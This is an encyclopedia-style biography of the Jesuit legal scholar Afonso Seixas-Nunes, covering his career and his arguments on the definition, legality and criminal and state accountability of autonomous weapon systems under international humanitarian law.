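# Afonso Seixas-Nunes SJ: Jesuit priest and scholar of the laws of war

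## Career: from law in Porto to the laws of war

Afonso Seixas-Nunes, born in Porto in 1973, is a Portuguese Jesuit priest and a scholar of international law. He studies weapons that find and attack targets without a human operator, and who is accountable when they kill people protected by law. He joined Boston College Law School as an associate professor for the 2026-2027 academic year, after five years at Saint Louis University in Missouri and earlier research at Essex and Oxford. Cambridge University Press published his main work, *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in 2022.

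Lawyers consult him, and so do militaries, because a defence ministry that wants such a weapon must determine whether the law allows it and who could stand trial (a commander, or perhaps a programmer) if it hits a school instead of a barracks. Seixas-Nunes has written on both questions since his doctorate.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how armies may fight and protects civilians. Its main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two Additional Protocols of 1977. In Saint Louis University's *Afonso Seixas-Nunes, S.J* (2023), a short interview, Seixas-Nunes explained that the names refer to the same rules but tend to attract different scholars. He said those who write about the "law of armed conflict" focus on what states may do to win, while those who write about "humanitarian law" focus on protecting civilians.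 His own book is subtitled *A Humanitarian Law Perspective*.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Stanford University's *Human Control and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the outline of a public lecture, explains that the talks have focused mainly on how to keep human control over the use of force. After more than a decade, the talks have not yet produced an agreed set of rules.

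### From Porto to Rome and London

Seixas-Nunes took his first degree in law at the Portuguese Catholic University in Porto, then joined the Portuguese Province of the Society of Jesus (the Jesuits) in 1998. According to his Boston College Law School biography, he went on to earn a philosophy degree from the Catholic University in Braga, where he won a prize, and a theology degree from the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He became a priest in 2010.

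He then moved to London. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict's *Afonso Seixas-Nunes*, he studied contemporary ethics at Heythrop College, then part of the University of London. The other biographies leave this out. After that he went to the London School of Economics (LSE) for a master's degree in human rights and international law.

In Jesuits Central and Southern's *Father Afonso Seixas-Nunes, SJ* (2023), a profile for his twenty-fifth year as a Jesuit, he recalled that the Portuguese Provincial, the head of the order in Portugal, had asked him to return to international law. Since then, he wrote, "my only concern has been to serve the Catholic Church". He believes that new technologies raise the question of what it means to be human, that the Church must be able to answer it, and that he shares responsibility for the answer. He also mentioned the loneliness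 of 16 years away from his home province, which would put his departure at about 2007, and called books his best and sometimes his worst friends.

### Drones, and the civilians without names

Seixas-Nunes has given two accounts of how he came to his subject. The first, about ideas, appears in Meyerhoff (2026), *Law Professor Fr. Afonso Seixas-Nunes, SJ, Contemplates AI, War and Human Dignity*, which traces his interest to the LSE, where he wrote his master's dissertation on drones in warfare. The Oxford institute gives its title as "US drone strikes in Pakistan during 2013", so he must have finished it in 2013 or later. He moved on to autonomous weapons for his doctorate. The more he read, he told Meyerhoff, the more he saw how complex and serious the problem was.

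Seixas-Nunes moves from drones to autonomous weapons in the opening lines of his book. A drone has nobody on board, but a person controls it from a console elsewhere. Research on artificial intelligence has since raised the prospect of weapons that need no operator at all. A lawyer who has studied a drone strike knows where to look for the person who chose the target, but that person may be hard to find when the weapon is autonomous. Much of his later writing starts from this problem.

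He gave a second, moral account when Saint Louis University asked what had drawn him to the field. He said his interest began when he read a law requiring the parties to a conflict to tell the families of soldiers and civilians how their relatives died. He observed that, in practice, the soldiers have names but the civilians often do not. "Nobody should be faceless," he said, adding that he had dedicated his life to these victims.

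He did not say which law he had read, but it was probably Article 32 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out the right of families to know the fate of their relatives. If he meant that article, his paraphrase was broader than the text, which refers to a relative's fate, while he spoke of the circumstances of the death. He also did not say in the interview whether he read it before or after the dissertation. The two accounts are still compatible, because an interest in drones explains why he chose to write about weapons technology, and the rule about families explains why the book gives so much space to who is responsible for deaths.

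### The Essex doctorate

In the book's acknowledgements, Seixas-Nunes names Professor Azeredo Lopes, who first taught him public international law in Porto, and three of his teachers at the LSE: Claire Moon, Ayça Çubukçu and Devika Hovell. He credits the LSE teachers with "enticing" him into a doctorate and into IHL in particular.

He wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Essex under Noam Lubell, an international lawyer, and Wayne Martin, a philosopher. Their combined expertise suited the thesis, in which he had to work out what "autonomy" means before he could examine how the law treats it. He also sought advice from people with experience of armed forces and military law, including Major General Timothy Cross of the British Army and Charles Garraway, a fellow of the university. Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland and Russell Buchan, then at Sheffield, helped him with what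 he remembers as seemingly "insurmountable challenges". He writes that the British Province of the Jesuits gave him all the support he needed over five years.

He began publishing for Portuguese readers while still a doctoral student. In 2017 the journal *Brotéria* published his article "Uma guerra pouco humana?" (roughly, "A war that is hardly human?"), on what he called autonomous systems of war. In 2019 he contributed a chapter on whether such weapons are compatible with international humanitarian law to a volume from the University of Lisbon's law faculty.

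He completed the thesis in early 2019, and Essex's repository received it that July. The title in the repository begins *The Legitimacy and Accountability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) and ends with a reference to IHL. The Oxford institute's page has "development" instead of "deployment", but Essex's own record is more reliable. The difference matters because developing a weapon and deploying it raise different legal questions. Several biographies also give the thesis title as the title of the book. The published book replaced "legitimacy" with the narrower word "legality", but kept the thesis's main argument that existing law is adequate for these weapons.

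### Oxford

In September 2018, Seixas-Nunes joined the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, part of the university's Blavatnik School of Government, where he worked under Dapo Akande, a professor of international law. Boston College and Saint Louis University both describe him as a postdoctoral research fellow, but the institute and the front matter of his book list him as a "visiting scholar" from 2018 to 2020. The institute's title is safer and fits the dates better, since he arrived some months before he had a doctorate.

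He held a second Oxford post as a junior research fellow at Campion Hall, the university's Jesuit hall. By then he had taught law in Porto and at Essex, and he was also lecturing at the University of Deusto in Spain. He later became a visiting professor at the Portuguese Catholic University, where he had studied.

### Saint Louis

In August 2021 he moved to the United States to join the law school of Saint Louis University, a Jesuit institution. Sources differ on his rank there. Boston College says he joined as an associate professor, but the law school's own page, *Afonso Seixas-Nunes, S.J*, lists him as an assistant professor, the grade below. The school still used that title in a programme of April 2025, so if he rose to associate professor in Saint Louis, it was late in his time there.

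He taught public international law, international criminal law and IHL. He also taught ordinary criminal law, and Meyerhoff notes that, as a Portuguese lawyer, he first had to learn the American version. He regards teaching outside the university as part of a Jesuit's work too. In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, he and his colleague Monica Eppinger held open teach-ins, including one titled "International Law: What You Need to Know".

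The war was also the theme of the first of two symposia that he organised for the law school. The school's records show that they took place on 14 April 2023 and 11 April 2025, although his official biography dates them to 2022 and 2024. The programme of the first, Saint Louis University School of Law's *The Legitimacy and Legality of War* (2023), announces a discussion of whether the rules on the use of force had survived the invasion. Saint Louis University's *International Scholars Travel for CICL and Law Journal Symposium* (2023) reports that one keynote speaker, Kevin Jon Heller of the University of Copenhagen, said politics explained the Global South's reluctance to hold Russia accountable. The other keynote speaker, Steven Hill, a former chief legal adviser to NATO, described the effort to collect evidence in Ukraine and noted that it had begun years before 2022, with the annexation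 of Crimea.

The Saint Louis University Law Journal published six of the papers in its *Symposium Issue* (2024). Only Daragh Murray's is explicitly about military uses of artificial intelligence; the others cover topics such as self-defence against terrorists and the role of consent in international law. In his introduction, *Foreword* (2024), Seixas-Nunes asked whether international institutions and international law were still effective in keeping the peace that the UN Charter promises.

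The second symposium was closer to his own research. Saint Louis University School of Law's *Contemparary Challengers in International Humanitarian Law* [sic] (2025) counts 122 armed conflicts worldwide and singles out Ukraine and Gaza. It promised 17 academics to discuss whom and what an army may target, what new technology changes, and how to hold anyone accountable. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame gave the keynote, on the prohibition of force as the first principle of the laws of war. Other speakers included human rights lawyers, the retired US Air Force major general Charles Dunlap, Geoffrey Corn, who directs a centre for military law at Texas Tech University, and Michael Swartwout, an aerospace engineer from Saint Louis University.

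Russell Buchan, who had advised on the book, and Marco Roscini of the University of Westminster spoke at both events. Since 2023, Seixas-Nunes has in turn been a guest speaker at Buchan's current university, Reading, and at Westminster, Texas Tech, Indiana, and law schools in Coimbra, Lisbon and Seville.

### Invitations from defence ministries

The book led to other invitations. By his own account, the first came from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, which asked him to join an international conference of experts on autonomous weapons, dated to 2024 in his biography. He also contributed a chapter, "Scapegoats!", to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a volume that Saint Louis University links to the ministry. The university announced beforehand that the chapter would assess the liability of military commanders, but the published version is about programmers and designers.

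In 2023 the Israeli military invited him to the fourth conference on the law of armed conflict held by its Military Advocate General, the army's chief legal officer. Tomer-Yerushalmi (2023), in *The Military Advocate General, Major Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi Opening Remarks*, welcomed more than two hundred participants to Herzliya, about half of whom came from abroad, from thirty countries. She announced a panel on how existing law applies to autonomy and artificial intelligence, and whether they need specific rules. Israel National News reported a three-day programme with practical workshops and a tour of the northern border area, where the army was to show its guests the threats it faced and the technology it was developing against them. Neither the speech nor the news report mentions Seixas-Nunes, so it is unclear whether he spoke or only attended. The conference took place some months before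 the war in Gaza began that October.

Less is on record about his other engagements. According to his Boston College biography, the Portuguese Ministry of Defence invited him in 2025, but the biography gives no purpose for the invitation. Three years earlier, the Lisbon defence journal *Nação e Defesa* had published his *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States* (2022), an article on the duties of states and the criminal liability of programmers. The biography also names him as an adviser on the creation of a Center for Security and Humanitarian Law at Aarhus University in Denmark, without describing his advice. American University in Washington lists him as a senior fellow of its Tech, Law & Security Program, but the program's page, *Afonso Seixas-Nunes, SJ*, repeats the Boston College text almost word for word and gives no dates or duties.

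Outside the military world, he spoke in 2024 at a meeting of the American Society of International Law on the Geneva Conventions at 75. He also writes about neural networks, and in 2025 he gave the keynote in Rennes at a conference of ERCIM, a European consortium of research institutes in computing and mathematics.

### Boston College

Boston College, another Jesuit university, announced his appointment in June 2026. According to BC Law Magazine's *Faculty Expands*, he joined as an associate professor with tenure. He was to begin teaching in September. In the magazine's *BC Law Welcomes Two New Faculty*, he called finding such an academic community "truly a dream come true".

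He also described a second line of research there, on private corporations in outer space and what their activities mean for transparency, human rights and the responsibility of states. He had raised the subject in Saint Louis in 2023, when he pointed out that NATO had made space its fifth domain of warfare in 2019. Boston College now lists a seminar in outer space law among his courses, along with human rights law and the laws of armed conflict.

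## The Essex thesis and the 2022 book: what an autonomous weapon is and when it is lawful

Seixas-Nunes's doctoral thesis had two aims, according to its abstract. The first was to clarify the debate's terminology, define an AWS legally, and show that it is a more sophisticated weapon and not a "new agent". The second was to show that AWS need not create an accountability gap, in which a weapon breaks the law and nobody is held responsible. The second aim depends on the first, because a machine that counts as an agent could also be held responsible.

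The book grew out of the thesis, and Seixas-Nunes still calls it "this thesis" in the introduction and in *Final Conclusion* (2022). He explains the technology first, in chapter 1, because he thinks nobody can discuss these weapons properly without a rigorous understanding of them. In chapter 2 he compares the definitions of five states (Ireland, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and reviews the arguments for a ban. Chapter 3 is about the meaning of "autonomy". He applies the laws of war in chapter 4 and discusses accountability in chapter 5, the longest chapter.

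### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Seixas-Nunes defines an AWS as a weapon system that people design and program for a mission, that can adapt, and that identifies, selects and engages military targets without human intervention. He explains the elements of this definition in an article for *Nação e Defesa*. Calling an AWS a "weapon system" means that it is not a new kind of fighter. "Designed and programmed" means that everything the machine does originates with humans. Military personnel, he writes, will establish the program's variables and weights and the structure of its learning algorithm, which leaves no place for "self-determination".

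This overstates what engineers control. They choose a neural network's structure and training data, but the training process sets its weights, often millions of them. A weaker version of his point still holds, because the machine does not choose its purpose.

He adds that people will program an AWS for a well-defined, specific operation, a point he thinks roboticists stress and legal scholars forget. Within that operation the system must be adaptive, meaning that it gathers new information after activation and uses it to pursue the mission. In "Scapegoats!", his chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), he calls adaptability the feature that separates AWS from earlier weapons. He pairs it with "assertiveness", a feedback mechanism that keeps the system on its objective as its surroundings change. If an army sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers in a valley and the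 launchers have moved, adaptability lets the drone look for them elsewhere, and assertiveness keeps it from attacking a fuel depot instead.

Seixas-Nunes's texts differ on the last element, "without human intervention". In *What happened to the Lubanga Case* (2022), a post for the publisher's blog, he writes "without human supervision" instead. A sentry gun may work without intervention while a soldier supervises it on a screen and can switch it off. In the *Nação e Defesa* article he expects humans to stay "in or on the loop", meaning that they approve each attack or can at least stop it. But in "Scapegoats!" he writes that the process of selecting and engaging a target will not allow the presence of an operator.

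The best-known official definition of an AWS comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012: any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Pentagon replaced "human operator" with "operator" in 2023, according to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

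Seixas-Nunes thinks this definition is too broad. In "Scapegoats!" he objects that it does not separate AWS from weapons already in service, such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. He argues that these weapons follow rigid rules and that people programmed their targets beforehand. The line is less sharp than he suggests, because the difference lies in how much the machine works out for itself, which is a matter of degree. Harpy finds a radar whose position nobody gave it, and people also choose the type of target in advance for a neural network that looks for tanks.

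The British definition, by contrast, is too narrow. A 2017 Ministry of Defence document describes an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and a 2011 document treated such systems as "self-aware". Seixas-Nunes thinks this shows an early confusion about the role of the human operator, which has hampered the debate since. A state that accepts the British wording can say that it has no autonomous weapons and plans none, because no machine it could buy understands a commander's intent. Phalanx counts as an AWS only under the American definition. An adaptive drone that hunts launchers on a preset mission also counts under Seixas-Nunes's definition, but probably not under the British one.

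He has given different answers on whether such weapons exist. In April 2022, in *Nação e Defesa*, he called them "now a reality" and cited Turkish drones in Syria, an Israeli swarm in Gaza and Russian drones in Ukraine. In July, on the publisher's blog, he wrote that they did not yet exist. The later statement fits his own definition better, because he offered no evidence that any of those drones could adapt during a mission. Scholars are still working on the definition, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for fitting definitions to their purpose.

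### Functional autonomy and the case against "quasi-agents"

In philosophy and law, an autonomous being sets its own aims and is responsible for what it does. Engineers mean much less by the word, and Seixas-Nunes takes their sense from Tim McFarland, a legal scholar who describes autonomy as a system's ability to reach goals set by its operator without needing continuous outside instructions. By this definition, even a simple network firewall is autonomous. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and ‘Autonomy’* (2022), Seixas-Nunes blames the confusion between the two senses on a "misappropriation of language". He calls the engineers' sense, as it applies to weapons, "functional autonomy".

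In *Nação e Defesa*, he gives an example of the confusion. The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen had written that operators must ensure that an autonomous system "can exercise constant care" for civilians. Seixas-Nunes objects that care is a duty of people. A state must make sure that its weapon complies with the law, but it cannot hand that duty to the weapon.

He argues that an AWS is an instrument rather than a "quasi-agent", however freely it chooses its route or target. An agent in the full sense acts for its own ends, whereas an AWS runs on an algorithm that people wrote for a goal that people set. He concludes that IHL should treat it as a weapon. The classification matters in practice because combatants, unlike weapons, have duties, may surrender and can stand trial.

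He also rejects a legal argument for the same idea. Under an old Latin maxim, whoever acts through another acts himself, which is how an employee's signature can bind an employer. Some scholars and roboticists would use the maxim to treat an AWS as a legal agent of the people who deploy it. Seixas-Nunes holds that the theory of delegation does not apply to AWS, because a task can be delegated only to a person and a weapon is not one.

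Hughes, Sweeney and Fijalkowski (2020) take the opposing view in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a doctoral thesis from Lancaster University. They reason that AWS select and engage targets without human intervention and "therefore, act as both weapons and fighters in combat". Lawmakers wrote the rules for weapons and for fighters with humans in mind, so those rules are hard to apply to a machine that does both jobs. Seixas-Nunes cites similar suggestions by Hin-Yan Liu and Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, that AWS blur the distinction between weapons and combatants.

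The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Seixas-Nunes shows that an AWS has no aims of its own, but his opponents need only point out that it decides whom to shoot, as soldiers used to do. He answers that IHL gives duties to people, whatever tools they use, and that a tool does not become a person by taking over a person's task. His position is weaker where the machine departs from its orders. He accepts that an AWS may misread its data, subvert the mission and break the law with no "link whatsoever with human behaviour", which is strange behaviour for an instrument, and much of his account of liability rests on this possibility. He also slips in his wording when he writes in the introduction that these weapons are, to all intents and purposes, capable of "acting of their own volition".

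### Three algorithms and a decision loop

Seixas-Nunes describes the software of an AWS as an "algorithm for the mission" with three parts, one for each stage of an attack. For the drone in the valley, the algorithm for situation assessment collects and evaluates sensor data on vehicles, roads, people and heat. The selection algorithm chooses a target and a course of action. The algorithm for situation management then carries the attack through as conditions change. This is a lawyer's model of the targeting process, and real software may not be divided this way, but the model lets an investigator ask at which stage an attack went wrong.

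He places the three parts in a loop adapted from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop, in which the faster side gains the advantage. Seixas-Nunes calls his version the OOSA loop. The index of his book gives the third step as "Decision (Selection)", so the letters stand for observation, orientation, selection and action. Replacing "decision" with "selection" fits his argument about language, since deciding is something a person does, not a machine. However, "Scapegoats!" calls the third step "decision" again.

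The selection step is also the hardest to inspect. Neural networks find predictive patterns in data, not causes, and a trained network is a "black box" because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. They also cannot predict how it will process a new input. In *Introducing Autonomous Systems of War* (2022), the book's first chapter, Seixas-Nunes concludes that AWS are unpredictable and that nobody can call them reliable.

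The same chapter uses two terms to describe what armies gain and lose. "Dissociation of risk" means that soldiers are no longer where the danger is, and "dissociation of communication" means that the operator and the weapon no longer exchange information and orders during the attack. The drones that Seixas-Nunes studied in London already brought dissociation of risk, and an AWS adds dissociation of communication.

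A military may also want the second separation. Jan Maarten Schraagen, the editor of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, notes that remote control fails underwater or when an enemy jams the signal, and that autonomy can keep a machine working in those conditions. Seixas-Nunes lists both separations among the advantages of AWS in chapter 1, but on the blog he calls the loss of communication "the other side of the coin". He writes that operators have never before trusted weapons enough not to intervene in the weapons' decisions.

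### Is the weapon lawful, and is this use of it lawful?

In *AWS and the IHL Requirements*, the fourth chapter of the 2022 book, Seixas-Nunes argues that because the laws of war are old and well established, roboticists have to prove that their machines will reliably comply with them. This reverses the usual view that autonomous weapon systems (AWS) challenge the laws of war. He relies on the International Court of Justice, which held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that humanitarian principles apply to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future".

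His test has two steps. A state must first establish whether the weapon is lawful in itself, under Articles 35 and 36 of Additional Protocol I. Article 35 prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and those that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. However well the drone chose its targets, it would fail this step if its warhead left fragments in the body that X-rays could not detect.

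Article 36 obliges a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If the reviewers found that the drone recognises launchers in open desert but confuses them with farm machinery in cultivated land, they could approve it for the desert only. In "Scapegoats!" Seixas-Nunes also wants commanders to learn from the review the system's strengths and weaknesses and the situations in which it might break the law.

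A weapon that passes can still break the law in use, so the second step concerns the attack itself. Three rules apply.

- **Distinction** allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. If the drone sees a lorry loaded with long irrigation pipes, it must not take it for a launcher. It must also recognise when a wounded crew member is out of the fight.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". One launcher beside a crowded clinic is a military objective, but destroying it may still be unlawful.
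- **Precautions**, under Article 57, require "constant care" to spare civilians and all feasible measures to avoid or reduce harm to them, which means whatever is practically possible at the time. If a school bus pulls up beside the launcher, those in charge must cancel or suspend the attack.

Seixas-Nunes thinks that facial recognition and methods for estimating collateral damage may help with distinction and proportionality, but do not guarantee compliance in all circumstances. An estimate of how many people are in the clinic does not determine how many deaths would be justified to destroy one launcher. In *Nação e Defesa* he takes up a related objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, that a learning system needs precise labels for its examples, but legal terms such as "proportionality" are deliberately vague.

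Precautions are harder still, because of the dissociation of communication. Seixas-Nunes admits in "Scapegoats!" that a commander may have neither the information nor the time to call off an attack when Article 57 requires it. In the book he discusses self-destruct mechanisms alongside precautions after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) likewise wants effective supervision, timely deactivation and, where necessary, self-destruction. It would put these requirements into a new treaty, along with a rule confining AWS to places without civilians, whereas Seixas-Nunes derives the duties from existing law.

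Some opponents would fail autonomous weapons at the first step of the test because they consider an unpredictable weapon indiscriminate by nature. Wood (2025) replies that the rule of distinction fundamentally governs how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves, so they should be judged by the conditions of their use. This supports the division Seixas-Nunes makes, under which the same drone might be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a town. The argument does not make every machine lawful, since Protocol I also prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

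The division is hard to maintain for an AWS, because targeting is part of the weapon. Reviewers can examine a rifle and leave targeting to the soldier, but they can hardly judge an AWS without asking how well it distinguishes a launcher from a lorry. Damian Copeland, an Australian legal scholar, therefore proposes a "functional" review that covers weapons law and targeting rules together, according to Brill's announcement of his book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* on the European Society of International Law website. A system that keeps learning after its review is even harder to assess, because it may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

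Seixas-Nunes concludes that existing law can deal with AWS, which does not mean that AWS are lawful. If roboticists must prove that AWS reliably comply with the law, and learning systems are as unpredictable as he says in chapter 1, many such systems would fail his test.

### Reception

The book has attracted little published comment. The main law journals do not seem to have reviewed it, and the publisher's page for Seixas-Nunes (2022) listed only eight citing works in April 2026. Such counts often miss books and reports, so the true number is probably higher.

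Amoroso lists Seixas-Nunes's book among the recent monographs on AWS in international law, along with Copeland's and four others published between 2022 and 2025, to show how much scholars now write on the subject, but without assessing its arguments. The hardback costs about 100 euros, and the London bookseller Wildy has announced a paperback for October 2026 at £29.99.

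## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law

A weapon may pass its legal review and still kill the wrong people. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, described significant hurdles to holding any person accountable for such killings under criminal or civil law. In *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the last chapter of his book, Seixas-Nunes (2022) replies that responsibility depends on what went wrong, and he assigns it separately for each of three causes.

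### Malfunction, accident and error

For Seixas-Nunes, a malfunction is a hardware failure, and an accident is a violation resulting from human fault in design, programming or maintenance. In an error, the software misinterprets its data and departs from the mission without anyone being at fault. The label "accident" is confusing because the word often implies in everyday speech that nobody is to blame, but he uses it for the only one of the three cases that involves human fault.

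Suppose an army sends a drone into a valley to destroy rocket launchers, and it destroys a farmer's lorry instead and kills the driver.

In the first version, the drone finds a launcher and fires at it, but a steering fin jams and the missile veers into the lorry. This is a malfunction, which Seixas-Nunes does not consider a new problem because any weapon can break. No individual is criminally liable, and the state's liability is the same as for a shell that goes astray. But if the fin jammed because a mechanic skipped an inspection, the case is an accident.

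Now suppose the missile works, but the programmer carelessly left out a check that requires the heat sensor to confirm what the camera sees. With the check in place, the drone would not have attacked the lorry. This is an accident, and the programmer should answer for it.

Finally, suppose that the hardware works, the code is sound and the tests went well. At dusk the neural network misidentifies a load of irrigation pipes as launch tubes, and the drone attacks. According to Seixas-Nunes, only the state that deployed the drone is responsible for this error.

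### Why errors fall to the state

On the publisher's blog, Seixas-Nunes gives several reasons why no individual should stand trial for an error. During the mission, the network collects data that neither the programmer nor the commander has seen, in amounts too large and at speeds too fast for anyone to check. Nobody can follow how the network reached its choice, and it is doubtful whether an operator can control it once it is active. Nobody involved has the guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, that a crime requires.

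State responsibility, the liability of a state rather than a person, has no general requirement of this kind. According to its index, the book's chapter on accountability draws on the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these rules, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and it then owes full reparation. A state's armed forces are part of the state, so in a war between two countries, the driver's country could claim compensation even if nobody in the other army did anything wrong. Seixas-Nunes concludes that there is no reason to posit a "responsibility gap".

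This does not fully answer Human Rights Watch, whose report was about personal accountability. Seixas-Nunes concedes that no person is held responsible for an error, but argues that the state's liability is enough. A state can pay compensation but cannot be imprisoned. In *Nação e Defesa*, he himself quotes the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities".

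State responsibility also requires a breach, and an error may not amount to one. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a lorry for a launcher has not necessarily broken the law, and a state could argue the same about its drone. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) therefore begin their analysis of state responsibility in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* by asking which acts and omissions would breach an obligation.

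Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, thinks the difficulty comes from the law's old uncertainty about mistakes, not from artificial intelligence. She finds that a state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon. If armies ever field systems that can change their own operating rules, she suggests treating those systems as agents of the state, much like its organs. This would make it easier to attribute their conduct to the state, but Seixas-Nunes could hardly accept it, since he insists that a weapon is not an agent.

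### The accountability trap

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Procedural Accountability Gap*, an article in the *Brooklyn Journal of International Law*, Seixas-Nunes (2021) argues that the deploying state is responsible for errors, then examines what states must do before deployment. The two most important duties are to "respect and to ensure respect" for the four Geneva Conventions, as their Common Article 1 requires, and to review new weapons under Article 36.

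In *Nação e Defesa*, Seixas-Nunes reads Common Article 1 as giving states positive duties beyond refraining from encouraging violations. Their forces need training in the law whatever technology they use. He cites the legal scholar Marco Longobardo, who holds that the military programmers of AWS must be experts in using them, to reduce errors that kill civilians.

Seixas-Nunes says states tend to fall silent about their obligations when the subject is weapons. He fears an "accountability trap", in which nobody takes the reality of autonomous weapons seriously and violations go unanswered. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its weapons reviews, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone tested the drone on farm vehicles.

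The article has "accountability gap" in its title, although Seixas-Nunes denies in his earlier thesis and later book that such a gap need exist. The word "procedural" largely removes the contradiction. The law identifies the responsible party, but there may be no procedure to make that party answer. The International Court of Justice, for example, can hear a claim against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The trap is therefore a serious weakness in his solution, because he assigns responsibility for errors to the party he expects to stay silent.

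### Why a programmer who foresaw the risk may go free

Seixas-Nunes does want people to stand trial for accidents, but the Rome Statute is an obstacle. This 1998 treaty founded the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries only natural persons. Article 30 of the Statute requires both intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

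In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), on the charges against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the judges distinguished three forms of *dolus*, the legal term for a guilty will. A programmer who wants the drone to kill farmers has direct intent. One who does not want this but knows it is almost inevitable has oblique intent. One who foresees that the drone may kill a farmer, accepts the risk and releases the software acts with *dolus eventualis*. The judges held that Article 30 covers only direct and oblique intent.

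Suppose tests had shown that without the heat check the drone mistakes one farm lorry in fifty for a launcher. The programmer knows this and leaves the check out to meet a deadline. If the drone is likely to meet only one or two lorries, a death is far from certain, and the programmer is not liable under Article 30. If the drone will meet two hundred, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 98 per cent. A prosecutor could then argue that the programmer knew a death would occur, although it is unclear whether judges would assess the risk over a whole deployment or attack by attack.

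Seixas-Nunes proposed in April 2022 to close this loophole by adding *dolus eventualis* to the Statute. The idea goes back to his thesis. He reasons that no one can expect a commander to understand neural networks, so the duty of care in an attack must extend to designers and programmers. They will also have to turn the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when it may fire, into code. He compares the danger to the scandals over the British Post Office's Horizon software and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised false debts against people on welfare. Poorly designed programs produced wrong results in both cases, but neither depended on a neural network that misread its surroundings, so they illustrate what he calls accidents better than what he calls errors.

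Leaving *dolus eventualis* out, he argues, would eventually mean "a decriminalisation of IHL".

The amendment would not cover every accident, though. Seixas-Nunes wants programmers to answer for "lack of due care" in assessing risks, but a careless person often does not notice the risk. *Dolus eventualis* applies to the programmer who knew about the one lorry in fifty and went ahead. A programmer who forgot the heat check is negligent, a lesser form of fault, and would still go free. Convicting that programmer would require adding a crime of negligence to the Statute, which Seixas-Nunes does not propose here.

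He ends the article by asking whether states would ever agree to the amendment. They have little incentive to. Seven-eighths of the court's members would have to ratify it. He names eleven countries as developing autonomous technology or opposing early regulation, and five of them (India, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States) do not belong to the court.

### What the court has held

On the publisher's blog, Seixas-Nunes wrote that the Lubanga case "opened the door" to holding programmers to a higher standard, because the ICC accepted *dolus eventualis*. Thomas Lubanga, the first person the ICC convicted, was a Congolese militia leader who recruited children under 15 and used them to fight. Several panels of judges ruled in his case over nearly eight years, and they disagreed about whether to accept *dolus eventualis*.

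A pre-trial chamber, which decides whether charges should go to trial, did accept *dolus eventualis* in the ICC's *Décision sur la confirmation des charges* (2007). The judges added a distinction that matters for programmers. If the risk of a crime was substantial, they could infer from the suspect's decision to go ahead that the suspect accepted it, but if the risk was low, the suspect must have clearly or expressly accepted the outcome. Badar (2009) points out in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* that the same chamber avoided relying on the concept in another Congolese case a year later.

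A different pre-trial chamber rejected the concept in the Bemba decision of 2009. The judges reasoned that the drafters wrote "will occur" when they could have written "may occur", and that the wording requires "virtual certainty". They found support for this reading in the negotiation records.

At the end of Lubanga's trial, the judges followed the Bemba decision. In the ICC's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), they held that the wording of Article 30 excludes *dolus eventualis*, and that the drafting history suggests the negotiators left it out deliberately. The majority still described the necessary knowledge as awareness of a "risk", though not a low one. On appeal, the ICC (2014) called this language confusing and said the trial judges should have avoided it. The appeals judges confirmed virtual certainty as the standard and found that the trial chamber had not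 applied a lower one.

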